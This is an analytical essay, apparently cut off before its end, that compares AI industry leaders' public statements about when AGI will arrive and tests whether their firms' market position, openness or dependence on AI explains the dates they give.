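Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, makes dated forecasts, but not about AGI. At the January summit he called AGI "very long-term" and warned that China might be falling further behind the United States despite the success of its open models. He also said that a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way of building AI, would "definitely" emerge in 2026. In June, Musk suggested that a Chinese model would probably match Anthropic's Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) treats this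 reply as a forecast for 2026. Catching up with a rival's model is much easier to date than AGI because the target already exists.

Tang set an extremely high bar for AGI in a letter to staff on July 11, 2026 (华尔街见闻, *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信*, 2026). He wrote that AGI is the sum of all human intelligence and not the wisdom of a single genius, and that the only test is whether it can create knowledge as original as the theory of relativity. His definition resembles what Musk means by AI that exceeds all humans, and his test is close to Hassabis's. He also announced a two-year plan called "Touch High", under which Zhipu would pursue AGI instead of short-term income from applications. He ended by saying that anything short of the summit would be failure. The two years are a period of investment, and Tang did not promise AGI at the end of them.

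Two days before the letter, Zhipu placed new shares worth HK$31.4 billion and said it would spend the money by the end of 2027. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走"三座大山"* (2026) reads the letter as an account of where that money would go. Market position may help explain why Tang talked about AGI that week, but it didn't lead him to name a date.

It is also unclear whether the market rewarded such talk. Jiang (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* that Zhipu's shares closed almost flat on the next trading day, while those of its rival MiniMax fell 17%. But MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had also just committed himself to AGI, pledging to take no salary until it arrived. Since both firms made similar promises, those promises can't explain why their shares moved so differently.

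Tang and Liang disagree about how much work remains. Tang wrote that existing methods were gradually resolving memory, continual learning and self-judgment, three problems that people had thought would need a new paradigm. He argued, for example, that releasing new models more often already approximates continual learning. Liang said nobody had made continual learning work. Both men publish weights, work in China and raised billions of dollars in 2026, so their business models explain little of this disagreement, which is about a technical problem.

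Zhipu's leaders kept describing how AGI could be reached without saying when it would arrive. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in early November Tang identified recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of developing AI, as a critical path to AGI and warned about its risks. A week later Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told a forum in Changsha that models were moving faster toward general intelligence. He listed four unsolved tasks and emphasized training on Chinese-made chips, according to 红网's *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (2026).

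Tang also has a political reason to present AGI as something for everyone. According to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026), he argued for open frontier AI while Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. When he wrote that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few people, he may have had regulators in mind as well as American competitors.

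### Whether openness predicts anything

The table sets the five firms' descriptions of AGI beside other features that might explain them.

| Firm | Country | Main business | Recent funding | Leader's view of AGI | Year given for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | Adapting and running models for businesses | €3 billion in September 2026 | A direction, and a poor answer to business problems | None |
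| Alibaba | China | Retail and cloud | Already listed; planned 380 billion yuan of AI spending | A step toward superintelligence | None in September 2025; reportedly already here in November |
| DeepSeek | China | Paid access to models | More than 50 billion yuan in 2026, its first outside round | The company's mission | 2026 to 2034, given in 2024; none in 2026 |
| Moonshot | China | Paid access to models | Valuation of $50 billion while preparing to list | A mission with no finish line | None |
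| Zhipu | China | Paid access to models, with many state customers | Listed in January 2026; HK$31.4 billion of new shares in July | The sum of all human intelligence | None |

Publishing weights does not predict how enthusiastically a leader talks about AGI. Four of the five firms treat AGI as a goal worth great sacrifices, while Mistral's Mensch is suspicious of the idea. Funding doesn't explain the difference, since Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu all raised large sums in 2026. Owning a cloud business doesn't make a leader reticent either, since Alibaba's Wu talks about superintelligence far more readily than Microsoft's Nadella or Amazon's Jassy.

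Country fits the difference in tone better, because Mensch, the only skeptic, is also the only leader outside China. But one European firm is too few to show whether his skepticism comes from Europe, Mistral's customers or Mensch himself. The Chinese leaders also differ. Wu reportedly thinks AGI has arrived, while Tang defines AGI so strictly that other leaders would call a system that met his definition superintelligence.

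Openness looks more useful for predicting dates. None of the five open-weights firms' leaders forecast a year for AGI in the 2026 statements described here, whereas Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who all built closed models, have each named a year or suggested a narrow range. This fits the argument that a firm gains less from announcing a near date if it can't keep AGI to itself. However, all five open-weights firms also trail the leading firms, and four of them are Chinese. Microsoft and Amazon avoid dates too, and did so before Amazon released Ergo, an open-weights model, in December 2026. A better test would be a firm that changed its policy on open weights but kept the same country and leader. Meta, which has moved away from open weights, comes closest.

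Chinese founders may be silent about AGI dates partly because they rarely speak in public. By January 2025 Liang had given only two media interviews, both to the same Chinese outlet, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Yang seldom gives interviews and has no public social media account. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* says Chinese AI founders tend to avoid the media and concentrate on building models. If a leader had a one-in-ten chance of naming a date in each interview, he would have an 81% chance of naming none in two interviews, but less than a 2% chance of naming none in forty. Altman and Musk speak so often that they would probably have named some dates even if they were no more willing than Liang to make predictions.

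Wu's keynote and Tang's letter were long, prepared statements about the path to AGI, and either man could have named a year, so a shortage of interviews doesn't fully explain why they gave no dates. Chinese technology companies usually talk about AI in a cautious, practical way, which may have discouraged them, although *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) calls Wu's speech a remarkable departure from that custom. DeepSeek also has political reasons for restraint, since it has become a symbol of the contest between China and the United States. According to ChinaTalk, Liang tries to protect the company by discouraging praise of individual researchers and insisting that its staff are ordinary people. Because he is trying to attract less attention, he has little to gain from announcing the year in which DeepSeek will build AGI.

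## Testing the pattern across firms

A single table of the leaders' statements makes it possible to check whether the firms that depend most on AI announce the earliest dates, and how often chance alone would produce the same order. The answer depends on the coding, and a reader could reasonably dispute any of these rules:

- The comparison covers three challengers, three hyperscalers and three open-weights firms. Moonshot and Zhipu drop out to keep the groups equal in size.
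- One person speaks for each firm, the leader who talks most about where its AI is heading. At Google that is Demis Hassabis, not the chief executive.
- A date counts if the speaker gave or repeated it between December 2024 and November 2026 and has not since replaced or disowned it.
- The date must refer to AGI, to a higher level, or to a goal the speaker offered when asked about AGI. If several dates qualify, the nearest counts. A range counts as its midpoint.
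- A claim that AGI has already arrived doesn't count as a date, because it depends almost entirely on the definition.
- "No date" is a result in its own right and doesn't mean a late date.
- Dependence is high if AI is the firm's main business, and low if the firm would stay very profitable without further progress in AI. Google, which is raising outside capital, counts as moderate.

| Firm and speaker | Dependence on AI | Model rank | Nearest date in force | What the date or definition refers to |
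|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | High | First | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Powerful AI, better than leading experts in most fields |
| xAI (Musk) | High | Lower | End of 2027 | Superhuman at anything digital |
| OpenAI (Altman) | High | Second | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher |
| Google (Hassabis) | Moderate | Third | Late 2028 to late 2029 | All the cognitive abilities people have |
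| Microsoft (Nadella) | Low | Lower | No date | World economy growing 10% a year |
| Amazon (Jassy) | Low | Lower | No date | No definition |
| Alibaba (Wu) | Low | Lower | No date | Human-like general cognitive abilities |
| DeepSeek (Liang) | High | Lower | No date since 2024 | No definition |
| Mistral (Mensch) | High | Lower | No date | Treats AGI as a direction only |

OpenAI is the hardest firm to code. Altman's September 2025 remark, which pointed to about 2027, is excluded because he later said he hadn't expected superintelligence soon at that time. The March 2028 goal is included because, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman described the automated researcher when asked when AGI would happen. A coder could instead use Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline, which gives Altman's date as 2030 and adds that his rivals expect AI to surpass people even sooner. That would put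 OpenAI behind Google.

The choice of speaker also affects the comparison. If Mustafa Suleyman represents Microsoft, its date would be nearer than Google's, because the 18 months he gave white-collar work would end in mid-2028 even if counted from December 2026, before Hassabis's range begins.

### How often chance would produce this order

The three challengers, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, announced the three earliest dates. If market position had no effect and every order of the nine firms were equally likely, this would happen by chance about 1% of the time, because there are (9 × 8 × 7)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 84 possible sets of three firms and only one consists of the challengers.

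This calculation ranks the five silent firms behind the four that gave dates, which breaks the rule about silence. Splitting the calculation in two avoids this. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine firms give dates, and six of them include all three challengers, a chance of 1 in 21. Among the four firms that gave dates, the chance that Google's date is the latest is 1 in 4. Multiplying the two chances gives 1 in 84 again.

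There is some evidence that dependent firms give AGI dates more often. The evidence that their dates are nearer is very weak, because it consists of one comparison between the challengers and Hassabis. His midpoint, in spring 2029, is only about a year after OpenAI's date, but in January 2026 his midpoint was 2033 and the gap was about five years.

Even 1 in 84 overstates the evidence, because people formed the claim after hearing statements from several of these firms. The evidence would be stronger if someone had written the claim down before collecting the statements. Adding firms that haven't given a testable date also makes the result look stronger. Including Moonshot and Zhipu, two such firms, would lower the odds to 1 in 165.

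### The shared OpenAI origin

The calculation also assumes that the firms are independent, but the leaders of all three challengers share a history at OpenAI. Musk and Altman were among its founders in 2015, and Amodei led research there before leaving to start Anthropic. They may have absorbed the same ideas about how quickly AI would improve. If the three firms count as one, there are seven units instead of nine, and the combined unit would come first by chance one time in seven, or 14%, which is too often for the result to be good evidence.

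Counting Musk, Altman and Amodei as one unit goes too far in the other direction. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, before the company's language models became well known, while Altman and Amodei worked together for longer. If Musk counts separately, there are eight units, and the probability that his lineage and the Altman–Amodei lineage take the first two places by chance is 1 in 28. The three men have also had years to learn from different models and customers. And not everyone at OpenAI started out expecting superintelligence soon. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports Altman's recollection that a decade ago it felt like a distant dream that he and his colleagues discussed over lunch.

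The firms' shared origin fits the selection explanation, since OpenAI attracted people who thought AGI was worth pursuing when most researchers didn't. That origin also makes it harder to argue that three firms independently chose near-term dates because each needed money.

### Moving firms between groups

The next table shows how the odds change under other defensible choices. Each figure is the chance of a result at least as favorable to the claim as the observed one.

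| Change to the coding | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three challengers hold the first three places | 1 in 84 (1%) |
| Google joins the challengers | Four challengers hold the first four places | 1 in 126 (0.8%) |
| Google joins, and the OpenAI lineage counts once | Two challengers hold the first two of seven places | 1 in 21 (5%) |
| DeepSeek and Mistral join the challengers | Five challengers fill the first three places | 10 in 84 (12%) |
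| DeepSeek and Mistral join, and the OpenAI lineage counts once | A challenger comes first of seven | 3 in 7 (43%) |
| OpenAI's date is 2030 | Challengers hold two of the first three places | 19 in 84 (23%) |
| Claims of arrival count as dates | Challengers hold two of the first three places | 19 in 84 (23%) |

Moving Google to the other group strengthens the pattern, and there is an argument for it because Hassabis's laboratory began as a start-up devoted to AGI. But Google's sources of income haven't changed, so neither has its dependence. A coder who moves Google because Hassabis now sounds like Amodei is using the result being tested to define the groups.

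The case for moving DeepSeek and Mistral into the challenger group is stronger, because both fit the definition as fully as Anthropic does. Adding them raises the odds tenfold. Three of the five challengers then give dates and two don't, so dependence alone doesn't make a firm's leader name a year.

Under a loose definition that counts claims of arrival, Alibaba, a cloud company, moves to first place because Wu reportedly said in November 2025 that AGI already existed. OpenAI and xAI follow, since Altman and Musk both announced a singularity in 2026, and Anthropic drops to fourth.

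Model rank predicts a firm's announced AGI date less well than dependence does. The three top-ranked firms gave two of the three earliest dates, and they would give at least two by chance 23% of the time. xAI accounts for the difference between the two predictors, because Musk names a near date although his models trail.

### Sutskever's long range

Ilya Sutskever's firm depends more on superintelligence than any of the nine, yet he gives one of the longest ranges in the industry. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, then started Safe Superintelligence. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that the company had raised $3 billion by that month. He forecast then that AI that learns like a human and goes on to become superhuman was 5 to 20 years away, according to a summary by Stephen's Lighthouse, *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on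 AI's future* (2025). The midpoint is about 2038, nine years after Hassabis's.

Sutskever gives a later date because he thinks current methods will improve for a while and then "peter out". In his view, nobody yet understands how to make AI generalize as reliably as people do. His definition doesn't explain the later date. He agreed with Patel, who interviewed him, that superintelligence would be a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that can already do every job. He compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager but without much knowledge. That is in one respect an easier target than the one in OpenAI's charter, since the system could start work knowing very little.

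Adding Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence to the original table would strengthen the evidence that dependent firms talk about AGI's arrival, but weaken the evidence that they give early dates. All four challengers would then give dates, which would happen by chance once in 42 cases instead of once in 21. But Google's date would be the fourth earliest of five, and chance would place it fourth or fifth 40% of the time.

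His forecast may suit his interests. A small laboratory would struggle to match the computing budgets of OpenAI or Google, so it is better placed if new ideas matter more than scale. Investors who believe him have a reason to fund his research without expecting revenue soon. *On Dwarkesh Patel's second interview with Ilya Sutskever* notes that the firm has considered releasing a product partly because timelines might be long, so the forecast may influence its plans as well as its publicity. He spoke before the rapid advances of 2026, and his range may have changed since, as Hassabis's did.

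### Huang's three versions

Jensen Huang made three statements about AGI in 2026, to three audiences. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI system would be able to "start, grow, and run a successful technology company". Huang replied, "I think it's now," then noted that Fridman had only asked for a company worth $1 billion and hadn't said how long it had to last (Keegan, *Jensen Huang*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang didn't think AI could run Nvidia. Building a company that reaches $1 billion and then collapses is a far lower standard than most definitions of AGI. Kahn's (2026) *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* mentions recent research papers that reached the opposite conclusion and proposed new ways to measure AGI.

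On an earnings call on August 26, Huang said only that "for many tasks" AGI had already been achieved, and he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He emphasized instead that AI was doing useful work and generating profitable tokens (the units of text that models process), and that more computing would produce more of them. Eleven days later he posted on X that AGI had arrived. In the same post, reproduced in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026), he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were coming.

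Huang gave the most cautious version on the occasion with the greatest legal risk, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), which opened with a warning that forward-looking statements carry significant risks. This fits the shading model, in which a speaker exaggerates less when errors have worse consequences. But OpenAI launched Astra between the call and the post, so Huang may have been less cautious in the post because the new model impressed him.

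Nvidia also shows why "challenger or incumbent" is a poor way to describe market position. It is an established company that needs no outside capital, and it returned about $26 billion to shareholders in one quarter (NVIDIA, 2026). But its income depends on AI as heavily as a challenger's does, since data centers brought in about $89 billion of its $96 billion in revenue that quarter (93%).

### Krishna's one percent

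Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, doubts that current technology can reach AGI. In late 2025 he put the odds at between 0% and 1% (IT Jungle, 2025). Few company leaders have given a numerical probability, but his would appear in a table of dates only as "no date". His estimate also covers only current methods, so he could expect someone to find a better method next year without contradicting it.

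He expects AI to unlock trillions of dollars of productivity in businesses, according to remarks quoted in Fortune (2025). He thinks this will happen as better hardware, models and software cut costs by a factor of about 30 over roughly five years, almost halving them each year, eeNews Europe reports. But he doubts that the companies spending most on data centers will earn their money back, and he believes part of their motive is to reach AGI first.

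These views suit IBM. In early 2025, a TIME interviewer asked Krishna why IBM wasn't training large systems the way OpenAI and Google were, and Fortune's *Inside IBM's rebound* describes his strategy as a bet on AI and quantum computing. IBM was sensible to save its money if enormous language models don't lead straight to AGI, but it would have missed an extremely valuable product if they do.

Krishna and Sutskever make nearly the same technical argument, that present methods are useful but won't be enough for AGI. Krishna runs an old company with many products, and Sutskever runs a start-up with none, so whether a firm is an incumbent or a challenger can't explain why they agree. Their agreement could come from a shared technical belief or from a shared interest, since each would lose if scaling up current models turned out to be sufficient.

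### Does the product predict better?

This suggests another rule, under which we would expect leaders to describe AGI as near or already here if their firms charge a premium for the most advanced models or sell the computing power behind them. We would not expect this of leaders whose firms sell something else, such as adapted models, cheap open models or an alternative line of research.

Sutskever, Huang and Krishna bring the number of leaders to twelve. Here, a leader's prediction counts as "near" if its midpoint is less than five years away, as does a claim that AGI has already arrived. A rule based on challengers and incumbents gets six of the twelve right: Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. It fails for the incumbents Google, Alibaba and Nvidia, whose leaders describe AGI as near, and for the challengers DeepSeek, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, whose leaders don't.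 The rule based on products gets ten right, failing only for Microsoft and Amazon, which sell large amounts of computing for AI but don't describe AGI as near.

The rule may have failed twice because Nvidia sells its chips once, while a cloud company has to rent them out for years. Trencseni describes Nadella's concern with building data centers that can take each new generation of chips, and calls it "the mental model of someone running a hyperscaler, not a research lab". A leader planning for a decade of steady rentals has little use for a single AGI date. An exception for cloud companies would make the rule fit all twelve cases, but only because it was added to cover the two that the rule had missed.

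The same problem affects the whole rule. Ten out of twelve is better than six, but the rule was invented to fit these leaders, and people can describe "what a firm sells" in many ways.

A fairer test would apply the rule to leaders it wasn't based on. Larry Ellison's Oracle rents computing power to AI laboratories, so the rule predicts that he will describe AGI as near, but at least one set of observers thought he didn't.

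### The TBPN chart

Those observers were the team at TBPN, a daily technology talk show. In the November 7, 2025 episode, *Elon's Trillion Dollar Pay Package, Breaking Down the State of AI*, Tyler Cosgrove placed ten company leaders on a chart. The horizontal axis was how "AGI pilled" each leader was, meaning how firmly he believed that AI would match the economic output of a typical person. The vertical axis was how much he needed AGI, by which Cosgrove meant how much he needed AI to keep becoming more valuable. That is a weaker condition, since a firm could need growing AI revenue without needing AGI.

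Cosgrove put Altman and Amodei among those who believed in AGI and needed it. Ellison needed it but didn't believe in it. Among the leaders who would be fine without it, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg leaned toward belief, Nadella sat near the middle, and Jassy and Apple's Tim Cook didn't believe. Musk believed strongly but needed it only moderately, and Huang was on the unbelieving side. On these placements, need doesn't predict belief well, because there were believers and doubters both among leaders who needed AGI and among those who didn't.

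The chart separates belief from need, which the claim about market position tends to merge. If need alone made leaders talk up AGI, Ellison should have done so whatever he believed, but to Cosgrove he didn't sound like someone expecting a superintelligent god.

The chart is weak evidence, though. Cosgrove judged belief from what leaders said and what their firms did, so the chart can't independently show whether they meant what they said. He had no numerical scale, and one of the hosts immediately disputed Altman's position on the chart, arguing that OpenAI was becoming a "junior hyperscaler" that would survive if models stopped improving. TBPN's episode notes also list Google's Gemini among the show's sponsors.

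Huang's placement shows how much the method depended on inference. Cosgrove reasoned that if Huang believed in AGI, he would use Nvidia's chips to train his own model instead of selling them. Less than five months later, Huang told Fridman that AGI had been achieved. Either Cosgrove was wrong about what Huang believed, or Huang wasn't using "AGI" in its usual sense. But someone who believed in AGI could also have good reasons to sell chips. Nvidia earned almost $60 billion in one quarter by supplying every laboratory, and it would have had to give up much of that to compete with them, with no guarantee of winning.

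Musk's position has changed for a different reason. The hosts thought he needed AGI less than the AI laboratories did because his rockets, cars and Starlink would do well without it. He has needed it much more since SpaceX absorbed xAI, but he was already predicting in 2024 that AGI would arrive soon.

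## Firms and leaders whose position changed

Leaders who change firms, and firms whose market position changes under the same leader, help separate the effect of a speaker's temperament on announced dates from the effect of the employer's finances. If market position drives the dates, leaders should give later dates or none after joining a firm that depends less on AGI, and earlier dates after joining one that depends on it more.

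Advances in the technology may shift everyone's dates in the same months that a leader changes jobs. One correction is to subtract the change in the forecasts of people whose position stayed the same. If the leader's date moves three years nearer and theirs move two years nearer, the new job can explain only one year.

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind throughout 2025 and until August 2026, could serve as this gauge, but his forecasts are unsteady. The middle of his range moved from 2029 to 2033 during 2025. By May 2026 he was saying that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes this to his growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. Amodei's window did not move in 2025. The correction could therefore be anything from zero to four years, depending on which person and months are chosen.

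The effect of a job change may be smaller than that. In the shading model's worked example, moving from the challenger to the hyperscaler would shift a leader's announced date by 1.75 years. That shift would be detectable only if the leader's forecasts were otherwise unusually steady.

### Shane Legg and the sale to Google

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has been just as steady. He published his forecast in 2009 and repeated it two years later, so sources date it differently. AIgazine describes a 2009 chart in which the most likely year for AGI was about 2025 and the mean was about 2028, while Windows 10 News Info dates the forecast to a post on his blog at the very end of 2011. The earlier date matters more because DeepMind was founded in 2010, so Legg had no company to finance when he first made the forecast.

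When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its average is later than the year by which it gives even odds. If Legg's curve was log-normal, a common shape with such a tail, and started in 2009, his average of 2028 meant even odds by about 2027.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so its founders no longer had to raise money from outside investors. *Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) reports that in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Legg again gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The incentive explanation predicts a later date after the sale, but his stayed the same. Technical progress could have moved his date earlier by exactly as much as Google's money moved it later, but that would be unlikely.

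Legg may have changed his definition of AGI instead. Losey describes AGI as machine intelligence equal to human intelligence in every respect. In a later interview, Legg gave the 50% chance by 2028 for "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. If he originally meant full AGI, his date has slipped to between 2031 and 2034, or by 0.2 to 0.4 years for each year since 2009. But he drew this distinction more than a decade after the sale, so the sale probably didn't cause it.

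Legg is an imperfect counterexample to the incentive explanation. He was DeepMind's scientist, and Hassabis did more to persuade investors, so Legg may never have had much reason to adjust his forecast to suit them. His record fits the selection explanation better, because he expected AGI in the late 2020s before he helped start a company to build it.

### Mustafa Suleyman at three companies

Suleyman founded DeepMind with Legg and Hassabis and had the same employer as Legg, but he expected AGI much later than Legg did. In October 2016, two years after the sale, he said that people were "many decades away" from AI replacing labor on a large scale (Vanian, 2016, *Google Artificial Intelligence Guru Says A.I. Won't Kill Jobs*). That December he put general AI at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), which gets his job title wrong. A couple of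 decades from then is 2036, eight years after Legg's date.

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection, a start-up that built a chatbot companion and raised $1.3 billion the next year. He now depended on AI investors, so the incentive explanation predicts that he would announce an earlier AGI date. But in November 2023 he called AGI hard to define and "a lot further out than a lot of people might think" (Newcomer, *Cerebral Valley*, 2023). At Davos two months later, he said he expected AI to make workers more productive for "the next couple decades" and called its effect after that an open question (Fortune, 2024).

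Microsoft, which had little need for AGI, hired Suleyman and much of Inflection's staff in March 2024. That December he said on a podcast that AGI was plausible within two to five generations of computing hardware, which could take up to ten years, and that AI could probably do most knowledge work in five to ten. He defined AGI as a general-purpose learning system that performs well in every setting where people can learn, including physical labor, and much of his doubt was about robots. The Verge's *Microsoft's AI boss and Sam Altman disagree* contrasts his hardware estimate with Altman's view that current hardware might be enough. Microsoft did have a reason to prefer a later date than OpenAI's, because its agreement with OpenAI at the time tied some of its rights to the arrival of AGI. Even so, Suleyman became more specific about AGI after joining a firm that needed it less, whereas the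 change in market position would have predicted a later date or none at all.

Suleyman has also made repeated forecasts about a single test, which avoids most of the trouble with definitions. To pass his "modern Turing test", an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million by inventing a product and building a business around it. The forecasts in the table come from 80,000 Hours, *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, Moonshots (2025) and Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026).

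| When he spoke | Employer | When AI would pass | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Inflection | Plausible in two years, with minor human oversight | 2025 |
| January 2024 | Inflection | Within five years | By early 2029 |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | Within two years | By late 2027 |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | The same year | 2026 |

Mustafa Suleyman's forecasts average 2027 from his time at Inflection and between 2026 and 2027 from his time at Microsoft, so changing employers made almost no difference. His two answers at Inflection were four years apart. Their wording accounts for part of that gap, because an event can be plausible in two years and still be likely to take five, and a test that allows human oversight is easier to pass.

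Suleyman's position changed again, though he stayed in the same job. Until the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited what his team could build. In the December 2024 interview he had said he cared about making AI companions useful "rather than pursuing the theoretical super intelligence quest". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that after the two companies renegotiated, he announced a team to pursue superintelligence. The team included researchers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). By February he was calling superintelligence his "personal mission at Microsoft". Of all these cases, this is the best evidence that a firm's position affects what its leaders say, because Suleyman dismissed the goal while his employer's contract restricted work on it and adopted it soon after the contract changed.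 He did qualify the goal as "humanist" superintelligence, by which he means a system that people can control.

His dates followed a different schedule. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the essay that introduced the team, refers only to getting closer to superintelligence "in the coming years". In December 2025 he told Bloomberg (2025) that systems able to set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously might start to emerge in five or maybe ten years. He also thought it inevitable that machines would do most work better than people within the next 20 or 30 years, and possibly much sooner.

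Two months later he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers "within the next 12 to 18 months". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes the passage. He expected teams of AI systems to be able to run large institutions in two to three years. The middle of his range for knowledge work had moved from mid-2032, in his December 2024 forecast, to the spring of 2027, about five years earlier. Over roughly the same period, Hassabis's range moved later by four years, so a general shift toward earlier dates doesn't explain the change.

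Microsoft's market position does not explain the changes in Suleyman's forecasts between December 2025 and February 2026, because it hardly changed in that time. His forecasts varied more in those two months than they did when he changed companies. He may have been impressed by AI coding tools, since he said most software engineers already used AI to produce the vast majority of their code. He was also trying to make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI and had promised that the company would have its own model that year.

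In June 2026 Suleyman partly retreated. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, treats this as a reversal, but Suleyman insisted that he had always meant tasks and had never predicted job losses. He had indeed said "most of those tasks" in February, and the claim that he would automate "all white-collar work" came from the headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*. But his examples did become much smaller. In February he spoke of what lawyers and accountants do at their computers, and in June of sending an email and putting together a PowerPoint, as quoted in Telecom Live's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman clarifies*. Microsoft charges many customers for each employee who uses its software, so in both months it had a reason not to predict that those employees would disappear.

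### Yann LeCun's doubts become a product

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025 and then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He left a company with large advertising profits for one that has to attract investors with its plans for AI, so the incentive explanation predicts that he would start describing human-level AI as near.

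Yann LeCun did not change his position after leaving Meta. According to Fortune (2025), he told the news agency AFP in February 2025, while still at Meta, that "just scaling up" large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would not be enough for human-level AI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that training LLMs, or training on text alone, would never produce human-level intelligence. He gave no year either time. The second statement is a little broader, because someone who doubts "just scaling up" could still expect language models to succeed with a few additions.

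LeCun argues that LLMs have done so well because language is easy. They can pass the bar exam, but the physical world is harder, which he thinks is why nobody has a domestic robot. He thinks a system that plans needs a "world model", an internal representation of causes and effects, to predict what its actions will lead to. AMI Labs plans to build one from video. It would predict at a more abstract level than video models that try to predict every pixel of the next frame. LeCun also said he couldn't imagine agents that work without being able to predict the effects of their actions. Agents built on language models have since done research jobs that take skilled people several days, which counts against his claim about agents but not his claim about robots.

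LeCun's doubts are now a selling point, since investors have little reason to back AMI Labs unless they think language models will fall short. But he held them before he stood to gain from them, so they look less self-serving than if he had first expressed them in 2026. Kahn reports that they made him unpopular at Meta, and the company's exclusive focus on LLMs contributed to his decision to leave. He is therefore a counterexample to the idea that dependence on AI makes a leader announce AGI early, and a good illustration of selection, in which a leader's beliefs influence which firm he runs.

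### Meta's turn toward superintelligence

Meta has changed its goal and its policy on open weights while keeping the same chief executive and main source of income. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would try to build general intelligence and release it openly. He gave no date and said he had no short definition of general intelligence. In an open letter that July, he defended publishing weights by arguing that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, didn't make its money by selling access to models.

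After developers received Meta's Llama 4 models coolly in spring 2025, Zuckerberg reorganized the company's AI division as Meta Superintelligence Labs. That July he wrote in another open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. On an earnings call in October, he said some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more. He didn't choose between them, but said Meta was building data centers early to be ready if the optimists were right.

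Meta should have more to gain from making AGI sound close after closing its models. Zuckerberg's language did become bolder, but he began to talk about superintelligence before Meta had closed its main models. He was also offering researchers extraordinary pay to leave other laboratories, and a recruit is more likely to join a company that seems to believe in the goal. Meta's case gives weak support to the idea that position affects tone. It is not evidence about dates, because Zuckerberg named no year of his own before or after the change.

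### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. The merger could have pushed Musk's AGI dates earlier or later. Starlink's income made xAI less reliant on investors who were betting only on AI, but SpaceX now had a very large share sale to promote.

Weeks before the merger, Musk said at Davos that AGI might arrive in 2026, according to Angelo. In September he said that it would come with Grok 5, a model without a release date. His forecasts for AI that exceeds all of humanity allow a better comparison, because he put it five years away in both April 2024 and July 2026. A forecaster who always says five years would have given the same answer without a merger, so the case is, if anything, evidence of habit and doesn't show whether market position affected his forecast.

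SpaceX also began renting AI computing to Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on it by 2029. That maximum is about four times what SpaceX's AI segment would bring in over a year at its third-quarter pace, but the final amount could be much lower. The title comes from Musk's earlier description of Anthropic's AI.

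The lease gave Musk a reason to talk up AGI even if his tenant, Anthropic, built it. His remarks in September only partly fit this motive. He conceded that his current models trailed Anthropic's Fable when he said that Grok 4.9 might match it, but he still linked AGI only to a model of his own. In November he announced, without naming a system, that superintelligence had arrived, so it is unclear whether he was crediting Anthropic.

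### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

In February 2026, Anthropic was worth less than half as much as OpenAI, but in May it was worth more. Its dependence on AI did not change, so the case can't show whether dependence leads firms to announce earlier AGI dates. It can still be used to test the popular idea that firms talk up AGI because they are behind their competitors.

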